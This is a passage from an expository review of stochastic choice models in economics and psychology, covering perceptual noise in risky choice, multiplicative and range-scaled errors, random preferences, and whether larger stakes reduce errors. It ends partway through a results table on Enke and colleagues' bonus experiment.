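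The standard rival theory assumes that people have a curved utility function for money and add noise of constant size to each option's expected utility. It also has two parameters, one for the curvature and one for the noise. The logarithmic model fitted better, both with the data pooled and person by person. In the closest comparison, with Gumbel errors and separate parameters for each person, the log likelihood on the held-back choices was −677.5 for the logarithmic model and −688.0 for the standard one. The statistical evidence for the logarithmic model is strong, but the gain in prediction is small. Over some 2,100 choices, it gave the option people actually chose a probability about half a percent higher on average.

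The experiment can't show that the noise comes from perceiving the numbers. Multiplying the top and bottom of the choice formula by $\beta$ gives

$$P(\text{gamble}) = \Phi\left(\frac{\ln(pX^\beta) - \ln(C^\beta)}{\sqrt{2}\,\beta\nu}\right),$$

and $pX^\beta$ is the expected utility of the gamble for someone whose utility of money is $X^\beta$. A person who perceives every number exactly, but whose errors are proportional to expected utility, would make the same choices with the same frequencies. (Some models of travel surveys make errors multiplicative in this way without any theory of perception.) The results favor multiplicative over additive error, whatever its source.

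### Noise that looks like caution

In the model, a person takes the gamble half the time when $X/C = (1/p)^{1/\beta}$. Since $\beta$ is below 1, this ratio is larger than the $1/p$ of a fair gamble. The person requires a larger prize because their impressions of the amounts are noisy, so they pull their estimates toward the middle of what they expect. This shrinks the ratio between the two amounts, so a prize twice as large as the sure amount seems less than twice as large.

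For example, a person might choose between $11.10 for sure and a 58% chance of $22.20, which is worth $12.88 on average. If $\sigma$ is 0.35, a value Khaw and colleagues use to illustrate their participants' behavior, someone with a $\nu$ of 0.1 takes the gamble 77% of the time, and someone with a $\nu$ of 0.2 takes it only 46% of the time. The second person looks averse to risk, even though both want only to maximize their average winnings.

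This would explain why people are cautious even about small bets, which has long been a puzzle. A smooth utility function is almost straight over a small stretch, so people who maximize expected utility should care very little about risk in such bets. Yet one of Mosteller and Nogee's participants, who could pay 5 cents for an even chance of a prize, was indifferent only when the prize reached about 10.7 cents, 7% more than a fair one. The economist Matthew Rabin argued in 2000 that a utility function curved enough to explain such caution over small sums would imply absurd caution over large ones. In the noise model, people demand the same percentage extra at every scale. With $\nu$ at 0.07 and $\sigma$ at 0.26, the values that Khaw and colleagues chose for this participant, the formula gives an indifference point of 10.5 cents. With losses, people instead appear to seek risk, because a large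 possible loss also seems smaller than it is.

If one parameter controls both noise and caution, noisier people should be more cautious. This was the case among the 19 participants analyzed, after excluding one whose choices were far from scale-invariant. Garcia and colleagues replicated this result and also found that people who made more errors comparing clouds of dots were both noisier and more cautious with gambles. Standard models don't predict these relationships.

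A simpler explanation could also account for the link between noise and caution. Everyone might have the same slight bias toward the sure option, measured in units of their own noise. Noisier people are less sensitive to prizes, so they would need a larger prize to overcome that bias and would again look more cautious.

The predicted caution also depends on people expecting prizes and sure amounts to come from the same range. In this experiment, the prizes ran from one to four times the sure amount, with two in the middle. Participants who had learned that prizes were typically twice the sure amount would shift their estimates of the prize toward a higher figure. With a $\nu$ of 0.2, they would be indifferent at a ratio of 1.64, below the fair ratio of 1.72, and would appear slightly risk-seeking. Their choices would still be scale invariant as long as the typical ratio stayed the same, but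 the model would no longer explain caution.

### Why bids depend on the size of the prize

*Cognitive Imprecision and Stake-Dependent Risk Attitudes* (Khaw, Li and Woodford, 2022) asked 28 students how much they would pay for a gamble, instead of offering them a sure amount. The chance of winning ranged from 5% to 95%, and the prize from $5.55 to $22.20. Some gambles involved losses of the same sizes, which students could pay to avoid. They bid with a slider and saw each gamble eight times.

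This time, the ratio of the bid to the gamble's expected value fell as the prize grew, most clearly when the chance of winning was low. With a 20% chance of winning, people typically bid more than the expected value for small prizes and less for large ones. The relative risk premium, which is the proportion by which a bid falls short of the expected value, therefore went from negative to positive as the prize grew.

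The same logarithmic noise can account for this. People pull their estimate of the prize toward the middle, so the bid grows more slowly than the prize. If the weight on the impression is 0.8, a prize four times as large multiplies the typical bid by only $4^{0.8}$, or about 3, so the bid falls by 24% as a share of the expected value. In a choice, people distort the sure amount in the same way, and the two distortions can cancel. A bidder has no sure amount to estimate, so nothing cancels the distortion of the prize. This is another reason for choices and stated values to disagree, besides the difference in noise that O'Donoghue and colleagues measured.

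This study provides modest evidence that people perceive prizes noisily. The best of the descriptive models that Khaw and colleagues compared had no effect of prize size when the chance of winning was 30% or more. Removing the noise in prizes from their theoretical model lowered the log likelihood by only 6 points, while removing the noise in probabilities lowered it by almost 390. People seem to have had much more trouble perceiving the probabilities than the prizes.

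### Precision goes to the values people meet most often

The theory of efficient coding predicts that the difficulty of telling $20 from $21 depends on which values a person usually encounters, whereas a fixed logarithmic scale would make it the same in every context. According to the theory, the brain has limited capacity for representing magnitudes and devotes most of it to the values it encounters most often. Neuroscientists developed the theory for sight and hearing. A familiar example is the short blindness after stepping from a dark room into bright light, before the eye has adjusted to the new range.

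Frydman and Jin (2020) apply efficient coding to money in *Efficient Coding and Risky Choice*. In their model, a fixed number of on-off units represents an amount $x$. Each unit switches on with probability $\sin^2\left(\frac{\pi}{2}F(x)\right)$, where $F(x)$ is the share of amounts the person expects to be below $x$. The person's impression of the amount is the number of units that are on. Suppose there are ten units and the person expects amounts spread evenly between $16 and $24. Then $18 switches on 1.5 units on average and $22 switches on 8.5, so the person rarely confuses them. If the person instead expects amounts spread evenly between $8 and $32, the averages are 3.7 and 6.3, and random variation makes the two much easier to confuse.

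Weber's law is a special case of this model. The smallest noticeable difference around an amount is inversely proportional to how common that amount is. If the frequency of an amount $x$ is proportional to $1/x$, the smallest noticeable difference is proportional to $x$. Small numbers are more common than large ones, at least in print, so a roughly logarithmic sense of number might be an adaptation to ordinary life. In an environment with a different mix of numbers, people's errors should follow a different pattern.

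To test the theory, Frydman and Jin had 150 students choose between a sure amount and an even chance of a prize. In the narrow condition, prizes ranged from $16 to $24 and sure amounts from $8 to $12. In the wide condition, prizes ranged from $8 to $32 and sure amounts from $4 to $16. Each student did both conditions in random order, making 300 choices in each, and 30 of the choices were identical in both. On those identical choices, an extra dollar on the sure amount raised the chance of taking it by 18.6 percentage points in the narrow condition and 13.7 in the wide one. Students also decided faster in the narrow condition, so their greater precision there did not come from taking more time.

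Those comparisons are between students in their first condition, and the effects were weaker after students switched. Students who went from the wide range to the narrow one showed a significant change in sensitivity to the sure amount but not to the prize. Students who went from narrow to wide became less sensitive even though they were seeing the 30 shared choices for the second time, which is evidence against practice as the explanation.

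A second task involved no gambles. Students saw a two-digit number, said whether it was above or below 65, and were paid for both speed and accuracy. The numbers came from 56 to 74 in one condition and from 31 to 99 in the other. On numbers between 56 and 74, students were right 95.0% of the time in the narrow condition and 92.3% in the wide one, so the wider range raised errors by about half. They were also slightly slower in the wide condition (0.611 seconds against 0.576). Neither risk nor the value of money can explain these differences. But the task rewarded speed, and people who take their time will rarely mistake 63 for a number above 65.

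Gaps and ratios alone don't explain these results. The shared offers had the same gaps and ratios in both conditions, but people's sensitivity to them still depended on the other offers they had seen. *On the Source and Instability of Probability Weighting* (Frydman and Jin, 2023) reports a similar effect for probabilities, in which people's valuations responded more strongly to the probabilities they encountered more often.

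### Choosing between two good options

In most of their comparisons, Shevlin, Smith and colleagues (2022) found that choices between high-value options were easier than choices between lower-value options with the same difference in value (*High-value decisions are fast and accurate, inconsistent with diminishing value sensitivity*). If sensitivity to value diminished as value grows, choosing between two excellent snacks should be harder than choosing between two mediocre ones with the same difference in value.

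They ran three studies. In the first, 44 people rated 144 snack foods from 0 to 10, and in the second, 50 people rated 107 abstract images. Participants then made 270 choices between pairs of items from the same third of the scale, so both items were rated low, both medium or both high. In the third study, 70 people learned that 12 colors were worth between 1 and 12 points, then chose between arrays of six colored squares to earn points that were converted to cash. A choice counted as accurate if the person picked the item they had rated higher or the array worth more points.

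In all three studies, people chose faster when both options were good. With the value gap held constant, accuracy rose with overall value for images and colors. For foods, the overall trend was not significant, but people were more accurate on high-value pairs than on medium-value pairs. Rushing leads to more errors, so it doesn't explain the faster choices. When people saw a message that high-value options were coming, they took relatively longer to choose, although the effect was clear only for images.

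Food ratings may not behave like sums of money, however. A sum of money is the same size whoever judges it, but people decide what each rating means as they use the scale. Someone might space their ratings so that a one-point difference is equally easy to notice anywhere on the scale. They would then choose as accurately between good snacks as between bad ones with the same gap in ratings, even if their enjoyment obeyed Weber's law perfectly. Ratings may also be noisier in some parts of the scale than in others. Shevlin and colleagues included the color study to deal with these problems.

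The color study has objective values, but people see only a color and have to remember how many points it is worth. There is no obvious reason why forgetting should grow with the number of points, and people may even have learned the most valuable colors best. Angelo Pirrone and Konstantinos Tsetsos offered another explanation, that good options increase motivation rather than sensitivity. In *Reply to Pirrone and Tsetsos*, Shevlin, Smith and colleagues (2022) accept that valuing options and deciding between them are separate processes. They add that some neurons respond less and less as rewards grow, but that these neurons may represent numbers rather than value.

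The finding has also not held up as a general rule. Pirrone, Sala and Evans (2025), in *High-value decisions are made quickly, with no consistent effect on accuracy*, reanalyzed 40 datasets, including those of Shevlin and colleagues. Choices were faster when overall value was high, except in tasks with numbers, but accuracy showed no consistent change. The exception was picking the brighter of two stimuli, where accuracy fell as both became brighter, as Weber's law predicts. On average, an increase of one standard deviation in overall brightness would lower someone's accuracy from 80% to about 76%.

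In tasks with numbers, accuracy fell clearly with overall value in two of the seven datasets, rose slightly in one, and did not change significantly in the other four. One of the clear declines came from a task with 75 people. Pirrone and colleagues credit this task to the same paper by Shevlin and colleagues in which accuracy rose for images and colors. A decline of that size would take someone from 80% correct to about 78%, while the rise for images would take them to 83%. Diminishing sensitivity therefore seems to depend on what people are looking at, even when the same research group runs the experiments. The weak average effect for numbers is not strong evidence against Weber's law, because the law predicts a large drop in accuracy only when the amounts vary a lot relative to their average, and the amounts varied more in some datasets than in others. For ratings of food and art, the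 evidence gives no reason to expect more errors between two good options than between two poor ones with the same gap in ratings.

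## Additive, multiplicative and range-scaled errors in choice econometrics

Khaw and colleagues chose the amounts in their experiment to test what happens when both options grow in proportion. Econometricians more often work with data collected for another purpose, such as estimating what travelers would pay to save an hour. They compare noise models by fitting each one to the same choices. The usual score is the log likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to all the choices people made. It is negative, and values closer to zero indicate a better fit.

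### Choosing between trips

Fosgerau and Bierlaire (2007), in *Circumventing the problem of the scale*, study choices between trips, where almost everything that matters is a cost of some kind. They combine the fare, the travel time and the other drawbacks of trip $i$ into a single positive cost $C_i$. Then they multiply this cost by a positive random error $\varepsilon_i$, instead of adding an error to it. A traveler prefers trip $i$ to trip $j$ when

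$$\mu C_i\varepsilon_i < \mu C_j\varepsilon_j,$$

where $\mu$ is a positive number that can differ from person to person. It appears on both sides and cancels, so the analyst doesn't need to know it. Taking logarithms gives

$$\ln C_i + \ln\varepsilon_i < \ln C_j + \ln\varepsilon_j,$$

which is the ordinary additive model with the logarithm of cost in place of cost. If $-\ln\varepsilon_i$ follows a Gumbel distribution with precision $k$, then

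$$P(i \text{ over } j) = \frac{C_i^{-k}}{C_i^{-k} + C_j^{-k}}.$$

This is the ratio rule again, for things people want less of, so saving 10 minutes matters more on a short trip than on a long one. (The multiplicative model needs a meaningful zero, since adding 100 to both costs would change its predictions. It also needs all the costs to be positive, or the logarithms don't exist.)

In a Danish survey, car travelers chose between hypothetical routes. On 8,589 of their choices, the additive model had a log-likelihood of −5,070 and the multiplicative model −4,304. Both models had the same number of parameters and assumed that everyone has the same tastes. Random guessing would give −5,953, so the multiplicative model improved on guessing by nearly twice as much as the additive model. It also did better than an additive model in which tastes varied with income and from person to person (−4,621).

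Fosgerau and Bierlaire ran the same comparison on other trips. The multiplicative model's lead, in points of log likelihood, was:

| Data | Same tastes for everyone | Varying tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Danish train trips | 172 | 239 |
| Danish bus trips | 297 | 319 |
| Danish car trips | 766 | 859 |
| Swiss rail trips | −8 | 26 |

On the Swiss rail trips, the additive model won by 8 points when everyone had the same tastes, and lost once tastes could vary.

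The multiplicative model may fit better partly because of differences between people. The 1,585 Danish car travelers made only five or six choices each, so most of the variation in trip size is probably between travelers. If people who make long trips are noisier than people who make short ones, the multiplicative model will fit well even if nobody becomes noisier as their own costs rise.

### When taste and noise stand in for each other

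Choices alone can't show whether people are noisier or care less, so a richer model of tastes can compensate for a wrong noise model. For example, if long-distance travelers are noisier than commuters, an additive model with one noise level for everyone can still fit the long-distance travelers' choices by giving them smaller weights on time and money.

This seems to have happened in a third data set, in which Swiss travelers chose between a train, a car and the Swissmetro, a proposed high-speed train. Fosgerau and Bierlaire fit 16 variants of the model, and the multiplicative form fit better in 10 of them. It was ahead by 200 points in the simplest variant and behind by 31 in the most complex. The six variants where it fit worse were all among the eight in which the weight on travel time depended on the traveler's sex, rail pass and reason for traveling. It fit better in all of the other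 eight, though in one case by a single point.

The largest of the multiplicative model's six defeats, by 297 points, is probably spurious. In that variant, the model scored −3,872, while a simpler version of it scored −3,600. A model can't fit worse than a simpler version it contains if the software finds the best parameters, so the true deficit was at most 25 points.

On the Danish trips, by contrast, the multiplicative model's lead grew when tastes could vary. This may be because the Danish routes had no labels, whereas someone choosing between a car and a train may have strong feelings about cars. Taste variation improved the additive model's score by a third on the Swissmetro data, but by only 9% on the Danish car trips and 3% on the train and bus trips, so it could absorb little of the noise in the Danish data.

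### When a more cautious person takes more risks

Choices between gambles are harder to model this way, because utility has no natural zero or unit. In expected utility theory, preferences stay the same if we add a constant to every utility or multiply them all by a positive number, but adding changes the ratio between two utilities and multiplying changes the difference. Most applied work adds errors of constant size to a standard utility formula without accounting for this.

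Apesteguia and Ballester (2015), in *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models*, show what can go wrong. In their example, a person chooses between $5 for sure and a gamble with a 10% chance of $60 and a 90% chance of $1. The utility of an amount $z$ is

$$u(z) = \frac{z^{1-\omega}}{1-\omega},$$

or $\ln z$ when $\omega$ is 1. Here $\omega$ measures risk aversion. It is zero for someone who cares only about the average payoff, and higher for someone more cautious. With a logit of precision 1, the model makes these predictions:

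| Risk aversion $\omega$ | Sure amount worth as much as the gamble | Expected utility of gamble minus utility of $5 | Chance of choosing the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $6.90 | 1.90 | 87% |
| 0.75 | $1.93 | −1.27 | 22% |
| 1 | $1.51 | −1.20 | 23% |
| 3 | $1.05 | −0.43 | 39% |
| 10 | $1.01 | −0.10 | 48% |

Someone with an $\omega$ of 3 would trade the gamble for $1.05, yet the model predicts a 39% chance that they choose it over $5. For someone with an $\omega$ of 0.75, who values the gamble at almost twice as much, the predicted chance is only 22%. This happens because the formula gives smaller utilities as $\omega$ rises. The utility gap between the options shrinks toward zero while the noise stays the same size, so the most cautious people appear to choose almost at random.

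Apesteguia and Ballester prove that this problem arises for any two gambles that cautious and bold people would rank differently, both with this formula and with the other common one, which keeps attitudes to risk the same when a person's wealth changes. Beyond some level of risk aversion, the predicted chance of choosing the riskier gamble rises as risk aversion increases. This also makes risk aversion hard to estimate, since two different levels can produce the same choice share. In the example, a person who picks the gamble 39% of the time could have an $\omega$ of 3 or of about 0.26.

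They then estimated risk aversion from 7,928 choices by 253 Danish adults. The estimate of $\omega$ was 0.66 under the additive model and 0.75 under a model in which risk aversion itself varies from one choice to the next. For the most cautious fifth of people, the estimates were 1.47 and 1.87. The gap widens with caution, as the theory predicts, but the comparison can't show which model's estimates are closer to people's actual preferences.

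Keffert and Schweizer (2024), in *Stochastic Monotonicity and Random Utility Models*, agree with much of this criticism but think it goes too far. They point out that more cautious people don't always prefer the safer gamble more strongly. If two gambles have the same worst outcome, someone who cares almost only about that outcome should be nearly indifferent between them, and a good model should predict choices close to 50%. This defense doesn't apply to the $5 example, because the worst outcomes there differ ($5 and $1).

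Keffert and Schweizer also used the Danish data, and estimated each person's risk aversion separately. When everyone had the same noise level in the additive model, the estimates fell in a narrow range. When each person had their own noise level, most estimates agreed with those from other models. Another of their solutions is to measure the gap between the options as the amount of money that would make the worse one as good as the better one. In the $5 example, this amount rises with risk aversion, so noise of a constant size in dollars would not cause the problem.

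### Dividing by the range of outcomes

The economist Nathaniel Wilcox had noticed the same defect in additive models earlier. Wilcox (2007), in *Stochastically more risk averse*, proposes to divide the utility gap by the range of utilities that the two options could yield:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = F\left(\lambda\,\frac{U(A) - U(B)}{u(z_{\max}) - u(z_{\min})}\right).$$

Here $U$ is expected utility, $z_{\max}$ and $z_{\min}$ are the best and worst outcomes in the pair, and $\lambda$ is the precision. Wilcox calls this model contextual utility. Adding a constant to every utility or multiplying them all by a positive number no longer affects the choice probabilities, because the constant or multiplier cancels. In the $5 example with $\lambda = 5$, the chance of taking the gamble falls from 29% when $\omega = 0.75$ to 1% when $\omega = 3$.

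Wilcox took the idea from experiments on hearing, in which people confused the same tones more often when they occurred among a wider range of tones. Frydman and Jin later found something similar with money. But in their experiments the relevant range covered all the offers a person had recently seen, whereas contextual utility uses only the two options at hand.

To compare noise models, Wilcox used an experiment by John Hey and Chris Orme (1994), in which 80 people chose between lotteries with prizes of £0, £10, £20 and £30. Each pair of lotteries involved only three of the four prizes. Wilcox fitted the models to 12,000 choices from three of these sets of prizes. He then fitted them again to just the two sets that included both £0 and £10 and used them to predict the 4,000 choices from the set of £10, £20 and £30. This was a demanding test, because people had picked the safer lottery 76%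 of the time in the first two sets but only 38% of the time in the third. With expected utility as the theory of preferences, the scores were:

| Noise model | Fit to 12,000 choices | Prediction of 4,000 choices |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | −5,311 | −2,409 |
| Ratio of expected utilities | −5,449 | −2,373 |
| Divided by the range | −5,297 | −2,303 |
| Random preferences | −5,348 | −2,357 |

Contextual utility ranked first in both columns. Its lead over additive errors was not statistically significant when the models were fitted to all the choices ($p = 0.24$), but it was significant when they were used to predict new ones ($p = 0.001$). Random guessing would have a log-likelihood of −2,773 on the 4,000 choices. Contextual utility improved on this by 470 points and additive errors by 363.

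The ratio model fit the 12,000 choices worst by a wide margin, although ratios had worked very well for Danish trips. The ratio of two expected utilities depends on which outcome has zero utility. Wilcox assigned zero utility to winning nothing, which is a natural choice for money but has no special status in the theory.

Wilcox repeated the comparison with rank-dependent utility, which allows people to overweight or underweight probabilities. Leaving the ratio model aside, switching to this theory improved the predictions by at most 21 points, while switching between noise models changed them by up to 113. Decision theorists have put far more work into theories of preference than into noise, but the noise model seems to matter more for predicting choices from a new set of prizes.

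The model's guarantee that more cautious people choose the safer option more often holds only for pairs with three possible outcomes. Apesteguia and Ballester show that it can fail when there are more.

### Random preferences

Another approach puts the randomness into the preferences themselves. In a random-preference model, a person evaluates both options without error, but their attitude to risk differs from one occasion to the next, as if they were in a bolder mood on some days than on others. (This was the second model that Apesteguia and Ballester fitted to the Danish data.) If $\omega^*$ is the level of risk aversion at which the two options are equally good, and $\omega$ is the person's typical level, then

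$$P(\text{riskier option}) = F\big(\lambda(\omega^* - \omega)\big).$$

The errors are additive here too, but on the scale of risk aversion, so a more cautious person is always less likely to choose the riskier option. In the $5 example, $\omega^*$ is about 0.19. With a logistic curve and $\lambda = 2.5$, roughly the value estimated from the Danish data, the chance of taking the gamble is 20% at $\omega = 0.75$ and 0.1% at $\omega = 3$.

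The model never predicts that someone will choose a dominated option, though people sometimes do. Four of the 40 pairs in the Danish experiment contained a dominated gamble, and to fit those choices, Apesteguia and Ballester had to add a fixed chance that a person picks the opposite of what they prefer. They estimated this chance at 5%, which corresponds to a lapse rate of 10%. The same problem arises when two gambles have the same average payoff but one is riskier. The model predicts that a person whose risk aversion varies, but who is always risk-averse to some degree, will never pick the riskier one.

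Bhatia and Loomes (2017) point out in *Noisy Preferences in Risky Choice* that additive models have the opposite problem, predicting far more violations of obvious dominance than people commit. They therefore recommend combining both kinds of noise, which also gave the best fit in earlier studies.

They warn that the combination can mislead anyone who infers preferences from majority choices. In their example, a person chooses between $5 for sure and an even chance of $10. The person's utility is a power of money, with an exponent that varies uniformly between 0.4 and 1.4 and averages 0.9, so the person is typically slightly risk-averse. Yet with logit noise of precision 1 added to the utilities, they take the gamble 53% of the time. Higher exponents make the utility gaps larger, so noise reverses the person's preference less often when they favor the gamble than when they favor the sure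 $5.

### Does each option carry its own noise?

All the additive models so far give every option the same amount of noise. A weaker assumption is that some options are noisier than others, but each option's noise stays the same whatever it is compared with. Butler, Isoni and Loomes (2012), in *Testing the ‘standard’ model of stochastic choice under risk*, tested this with 138 students. One bet was a long shot, a 25% chance of £40. The safer bet was a 90% chance of £10 for half the students and a 65% chance of £10 for the rest. The students chose between each bet and sure sums of £4 to £10, and between each bet and a third bet that paid £60 with a probability that varied from 10% to 25%.

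As the alternative improves, fewer people choose the bet, and this decline is more gradual when the comparison is noisier. The decline was more gradual for the long shot when the alternatives were sure sums, but for the safer bets when they were the chances of £60. Individual students showed the same reversal, with 101 changing in this direction and 19 in the opposite one. If each option had its own independent noise, the same bet would have shown the more gradual decline against both kinds of alternative. The reversal therefore rules out models of that kind, as well as constant noise.

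Contextual utility can explain only half the pattern. When the bets are compared with sure sums, outcomes range from £0 to £40 for the long shot but only from £0 to £10 for the safer bets, so the long shot should look noisier. When they are compared with a chance of £60, outcomes range from £0 to £60 for every bet, so the model does not predict that the order will reverse.

Random preferences can explain both halves of the pattern. Suppose utility is a power of money, with an exponent that varies between 0.5 when a person is cautious and 1.5 when they are bold. The long shot is then worth between £2.50 and £15.87 in sure money, while a 90% chance of £10 is worth between £8.10 and £9.32. Choices between a bet and a sure sum therefore depend much more on mood when the bet is the long shot. But if we instead value each bet by the chance of winning £60 that would be equally good, that chance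 falls only from 20% to 14% for the long shot as the exponent rises, compared with 37% to 6% for the safer bet. The long shot and the chance of £60 are both risky, so a change of mood affects them in much the same way. Butler and colleagues reproduced the pattern with a similar calculation, using parameters chosen for illustration rather than fitted. Another model, by the economist Pavlo Blavatskyy, also reproduced it.

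### How the noise model changes what counts as a violation

The choice between these models also affects a long dispute about expected utility theory. In a standard test, people choose between a sure amount and a risky one, then between the same two amounts with both chances of winning cut to, say, a quarter of their original values. Expected utility theory implies the same preference both times. In many experiments, people favored the sure amount in the first choice and moved toward the riskier option in the second, a shift known as the common ratio effect.

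Additive noise alone can produce such a shift. Dividing both probabilities by four also divides the utility gap by four, so a person who picks the sure amount 73% of the time in the first choice will pick the less risky option only 56% of the time in the second. A random-preference model with expected utility predicts 73% in both choices.

Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, propose counting a violation only when the majority preference reverses, a test that works for both models. They applied it to 143 earlier experiments and found the common ratio effect in 41% and the opposite effect in 7%. In an earlier survey, which didn't require the majority to reverse, 78% of the same experiments were classed as consistent with the effect. So noise may account for many of the reported cases, but it doesn't explain why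 the remaining reversals go mostly one way.

### Better noise models don't remove every reversal

Sung and Wincelberg (2026), in *Risk Aversion Reversals*, prove that keeping the usual utility formulas and giving each person their own noise, as Keffert and Schweizer did, can't in general fix the problem of risk aversion. In their example, Anne has a risk aversion of 0.8 and Bob one of 0.3, and Bob's noise has twice the variance of Anne's. Offered $10 for sure or an even chance of $4 or $16, Anne takes the sure amount 65% of the time and Bob 62%. When all the amounts triple, Anne takes it 69% of the time and Bob 74%, so Bob now chooses the sure amount more often than Anne even though he is less risk-averse.

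With these formulas, tripling all amounts multiplies Anne's utility gap by $3^{0.2}$, or 1.25, and Bob's by $3^{0.7}$, or 2.16. If Anne is more precise, Bob still overtakes her, but at a larger multiple.

Sung and Wincelberg show that reversals depend on how sharply the two utility functions bend, as measured by their second derivatives. If Bob's second derivative divided by Anne's grows without limit, there will be reversals whatever noise each of them has, even if the noise varies smoothly from one pair of lotteries to another. If the ratio stays bounded, some noise levels avoid reversals. For Anne and Bob, the ratio is $0.375\sqrt{z}$ at an amount $z$, which grows without limit. Sung and Wincelberg recommend other utility functions for which the ratio stays bounded, such as weighted sums of two standard ones.

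The theorem is less damaging when the amounts are limited. If nothing on offer exceeds $100, the ratio for Anne and Bob peaks at 3.75, and reversals do not occur if the standard deviation of Bob's noise is at least 3.75 times Anne's. In the example, Bob's is only 1.4 times Anne's. Cautious people may be less noisy. Sung and Wincelberg cite a 2017 experiment by David Bruner in which more risk-averse people less often chose the riskier of two gambles with the same average payoff. But an analyst would still have to check that the difference in noise is large enough for the amounts in question.

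### Which scaling fits which choices

Models with additive errors did worst when they had to fit options of very different sizes, as with the Danish trips, or predict choices over a new set of prizes, as in the Hey and Orme experiment. In both cases, the better models divided the value difference by a quantity that grows with the amounts involved. For trips this could be the cost itself, because cost has a meaningful zero. For gambles it was the range of outcomes, which doesn't depend on where zero is. The scale invariance that Khaw and colleagues found is compatible with either approach. If utility is a power of money, multiplying every payoff by the same number leaves the choice probabilities unchanged in the ratio, range-scaled and random-preference models, but not in the additive one.

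Additive errors held up where differences in taste explained much of the variation, as in the richest Swissmetro models. Butler and colleagues' results fit neither the additive nor the range-scaled model, because the noise depended on how the two options differed as well as on their size.

Wilcox concludes that if noise grows with the range of possible payoffs, experimenters may do little to reduce errors by multiplying all payoffs, and could do better by narrowing the range while keeping the gap between the options the same.

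## Stakes: do people make fewer errors when more depends on the choice?

Wilcox's conclusion goes against the common belief among economists that people make mistakes in experiments because too little depends on their choices. In 1986 the economist Richard Thaler described the usual reply to an embarrassing experimental result: "If the stakes are large enough, people will get it right." He added that this was an empirical question.

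An experimenter can raise the stakes in two ways. One is to multiply every payoff, so that a choice between $10 and $12 becomes one between $40 and $48. This changes the options themselves, and perhaps also what people prefer. The other is to keep the question the same and pay more for a correct answer, for example $4 instead of $1 for saying which of two clouds has more dots. This only works if the question has a correct answer, but the higher payment can't change what that answer is.

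If noise is a constant number of dollars, multiplying all payoffs by four also multiplies the log odds of choosing the better option by four. Someone who was right 73% of the time (log odds of 1) would then be right 98% of the time. Under the ratio rule, accuracy would not change. If noise is constant in utility instead of dollars, and utility is the square root of money, the utility gap between the options only doubles, and accuracy rises to 88%. So a weak response to larger payoffs could mean that noise grows with the payoffs, or that people care less about each additional dollar.

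Whether higher pay for correct answers reduces errors depends on where the errors come from. If they arise in perception and people can do nothing about them, higher pay has no effect. In Duffy and Smith's line experiment, for example, doubling the pay made no detectable difference to accuracy. If people can reduce their errors by looking longer to gather more evidence, a larger reward should give them more reason to do so.

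### How much attention is worth paying?

Rational inattention is an economic theory of how much care people should take. It assumes that people can find out which option is better, but that doing so takes money, time or mental effort.

Take a question with two possible answers that seem equally likely at first. A correct answer pays $w$, a wrong one pays nothing, and the person decides how much to learn before answering. If they end up correct with probability $p$, the theory measures how much they have learned by the fall in their uncertainty (its entropy), which is

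$$\ln 2 + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p).$$

This is zero for a coin flip and $\ln 2$ for a person who is always right. If each unit of information costs $\kappa$, the person maximizes $wp$ minus $\kappa$ times this quantity. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$w = \kappa \ln\frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-w/\kappa}}.$$

This is the logit with precision $1/\kappa$. If $\kappa$ is $1, the person is right 73% of the time for a reward of $1, 88% for $2 and 98% for $4. Accuracy never reaches 100%, because the marginal cost of accuracy grows without limit as $p$ approaches 1.

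Matějka and McKay (2015), in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, proved the general result. The logit holds for any number of options, as long as they all look alike before the person starts learning. Otherwise, the log odds between options $i$ and $j$ are

$$\frac{v_i - v_j}{\kappa} + \ln\frac{P_i^0}{P_j^0},$$

where $P_i^0$ is how often the person chooses option $i$ overall. The second term favors options that seemed good in advance. It counts for more when information is expensive, since people then rely more on what they already believed.

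In the rational inattention model, multiplying all payoffs by four has the same effect as cutting the cost of information to a quarter. For options that look alike, the model predicts the same choices as constant noise does, but for a different reason. Under constant noise, people are no more careful and make fewer errors only because the payoff gap is larger, whereas under rational inattention they pay more attention, so they should also take more time.

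The prediction depends on people being able to take in more information when the stakes are higher. Matějka and McKay mention an alternative in which a person can take in only a fixed amount. Someone who can extract only 0.53 bits about a question with two equally likely answers will be right 90% of the time, whether the reward is one dollar or a thousand.

Experiments support the idea that people adjust their attention, but by less than the formula requires. Dean and Neligh (2023), in *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, showed people a screen of red and blue balls and had them choose between actions whose payoffs depended on the share of red ones. There was no time limit, so anyone willing to count could be certain of the answer. People paid more attention when the incentives were larger, but their choices did not fit a model in which the cost of attention is proportional to the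 fall in entropy. A more flexible cost function fitted better. It allows the response to incentives to be weaker or stronger, and some shares of red balls to be harder to tell apart than others.

Caplin and Dean, in *Behavioral Implications of Rational Inattention with Shannon Entropy*, had also found that mistakes respond less to incentives than the standard formula implies. In the two-answer example, the formula predicts that doubling the reward squares the odds of a correct answer, so a person who is right three times out of four should become right nine times out of ten. People improve less than that. Dewan and Neligh (2019), in *Estimating Information Cost Functions in Models of Rational Inattention*, varied the reward in small steps in simple perceptual tasks, and most participants did better as it rose.

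### A month's income for a correct answer

The largest test of rewards for accuracy used a different kind of question, one on which people are known to make systematic mistakes. In *Cognitive Biases*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023) had 1,236 students in Nairobi first answer two such questions for a flat payment. In the second part, the researchers randomly assigned sessions to a bonus of 130 or 13,000 Kenyan shillings (about $1.30 or $130) for a correct answer. The larger bonus exceeded the median student's monthly earnings of 12,000 shillings.

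One of the problems comes from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. A bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, and the bat costs 100 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10, but it costs 5. In another problem, the student must estimate how likely a woman is to have breast cancer after a positive mammogram, when 1% of women have it, mammograms detect 80% of cancers, and 9.6% of healthy women also test positive. The answer is about 8%, but people tend to give much higher figures because they neglect how rare the disease is. In a third, four cards show 3, 8, green and brown, and the student must check whether every card with an even number is green on the other side. The student should turn over the 8 and the brown card, but many people turn over the green one.

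Enke and colleagues also used easier versions of the last two problems. The easier medical problem stated the numbers as counts of women and included a diagram, and the easier card problem was about checking the ages of people drinking in a bar. The results for the two bonuses were:

| Problem | Correct, small bonus | Correct, large bonus | Largest gain in 95% interval | Increase in time spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
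| Cognitive Reflection Test | 38% | 48% | 18 points | 35% |
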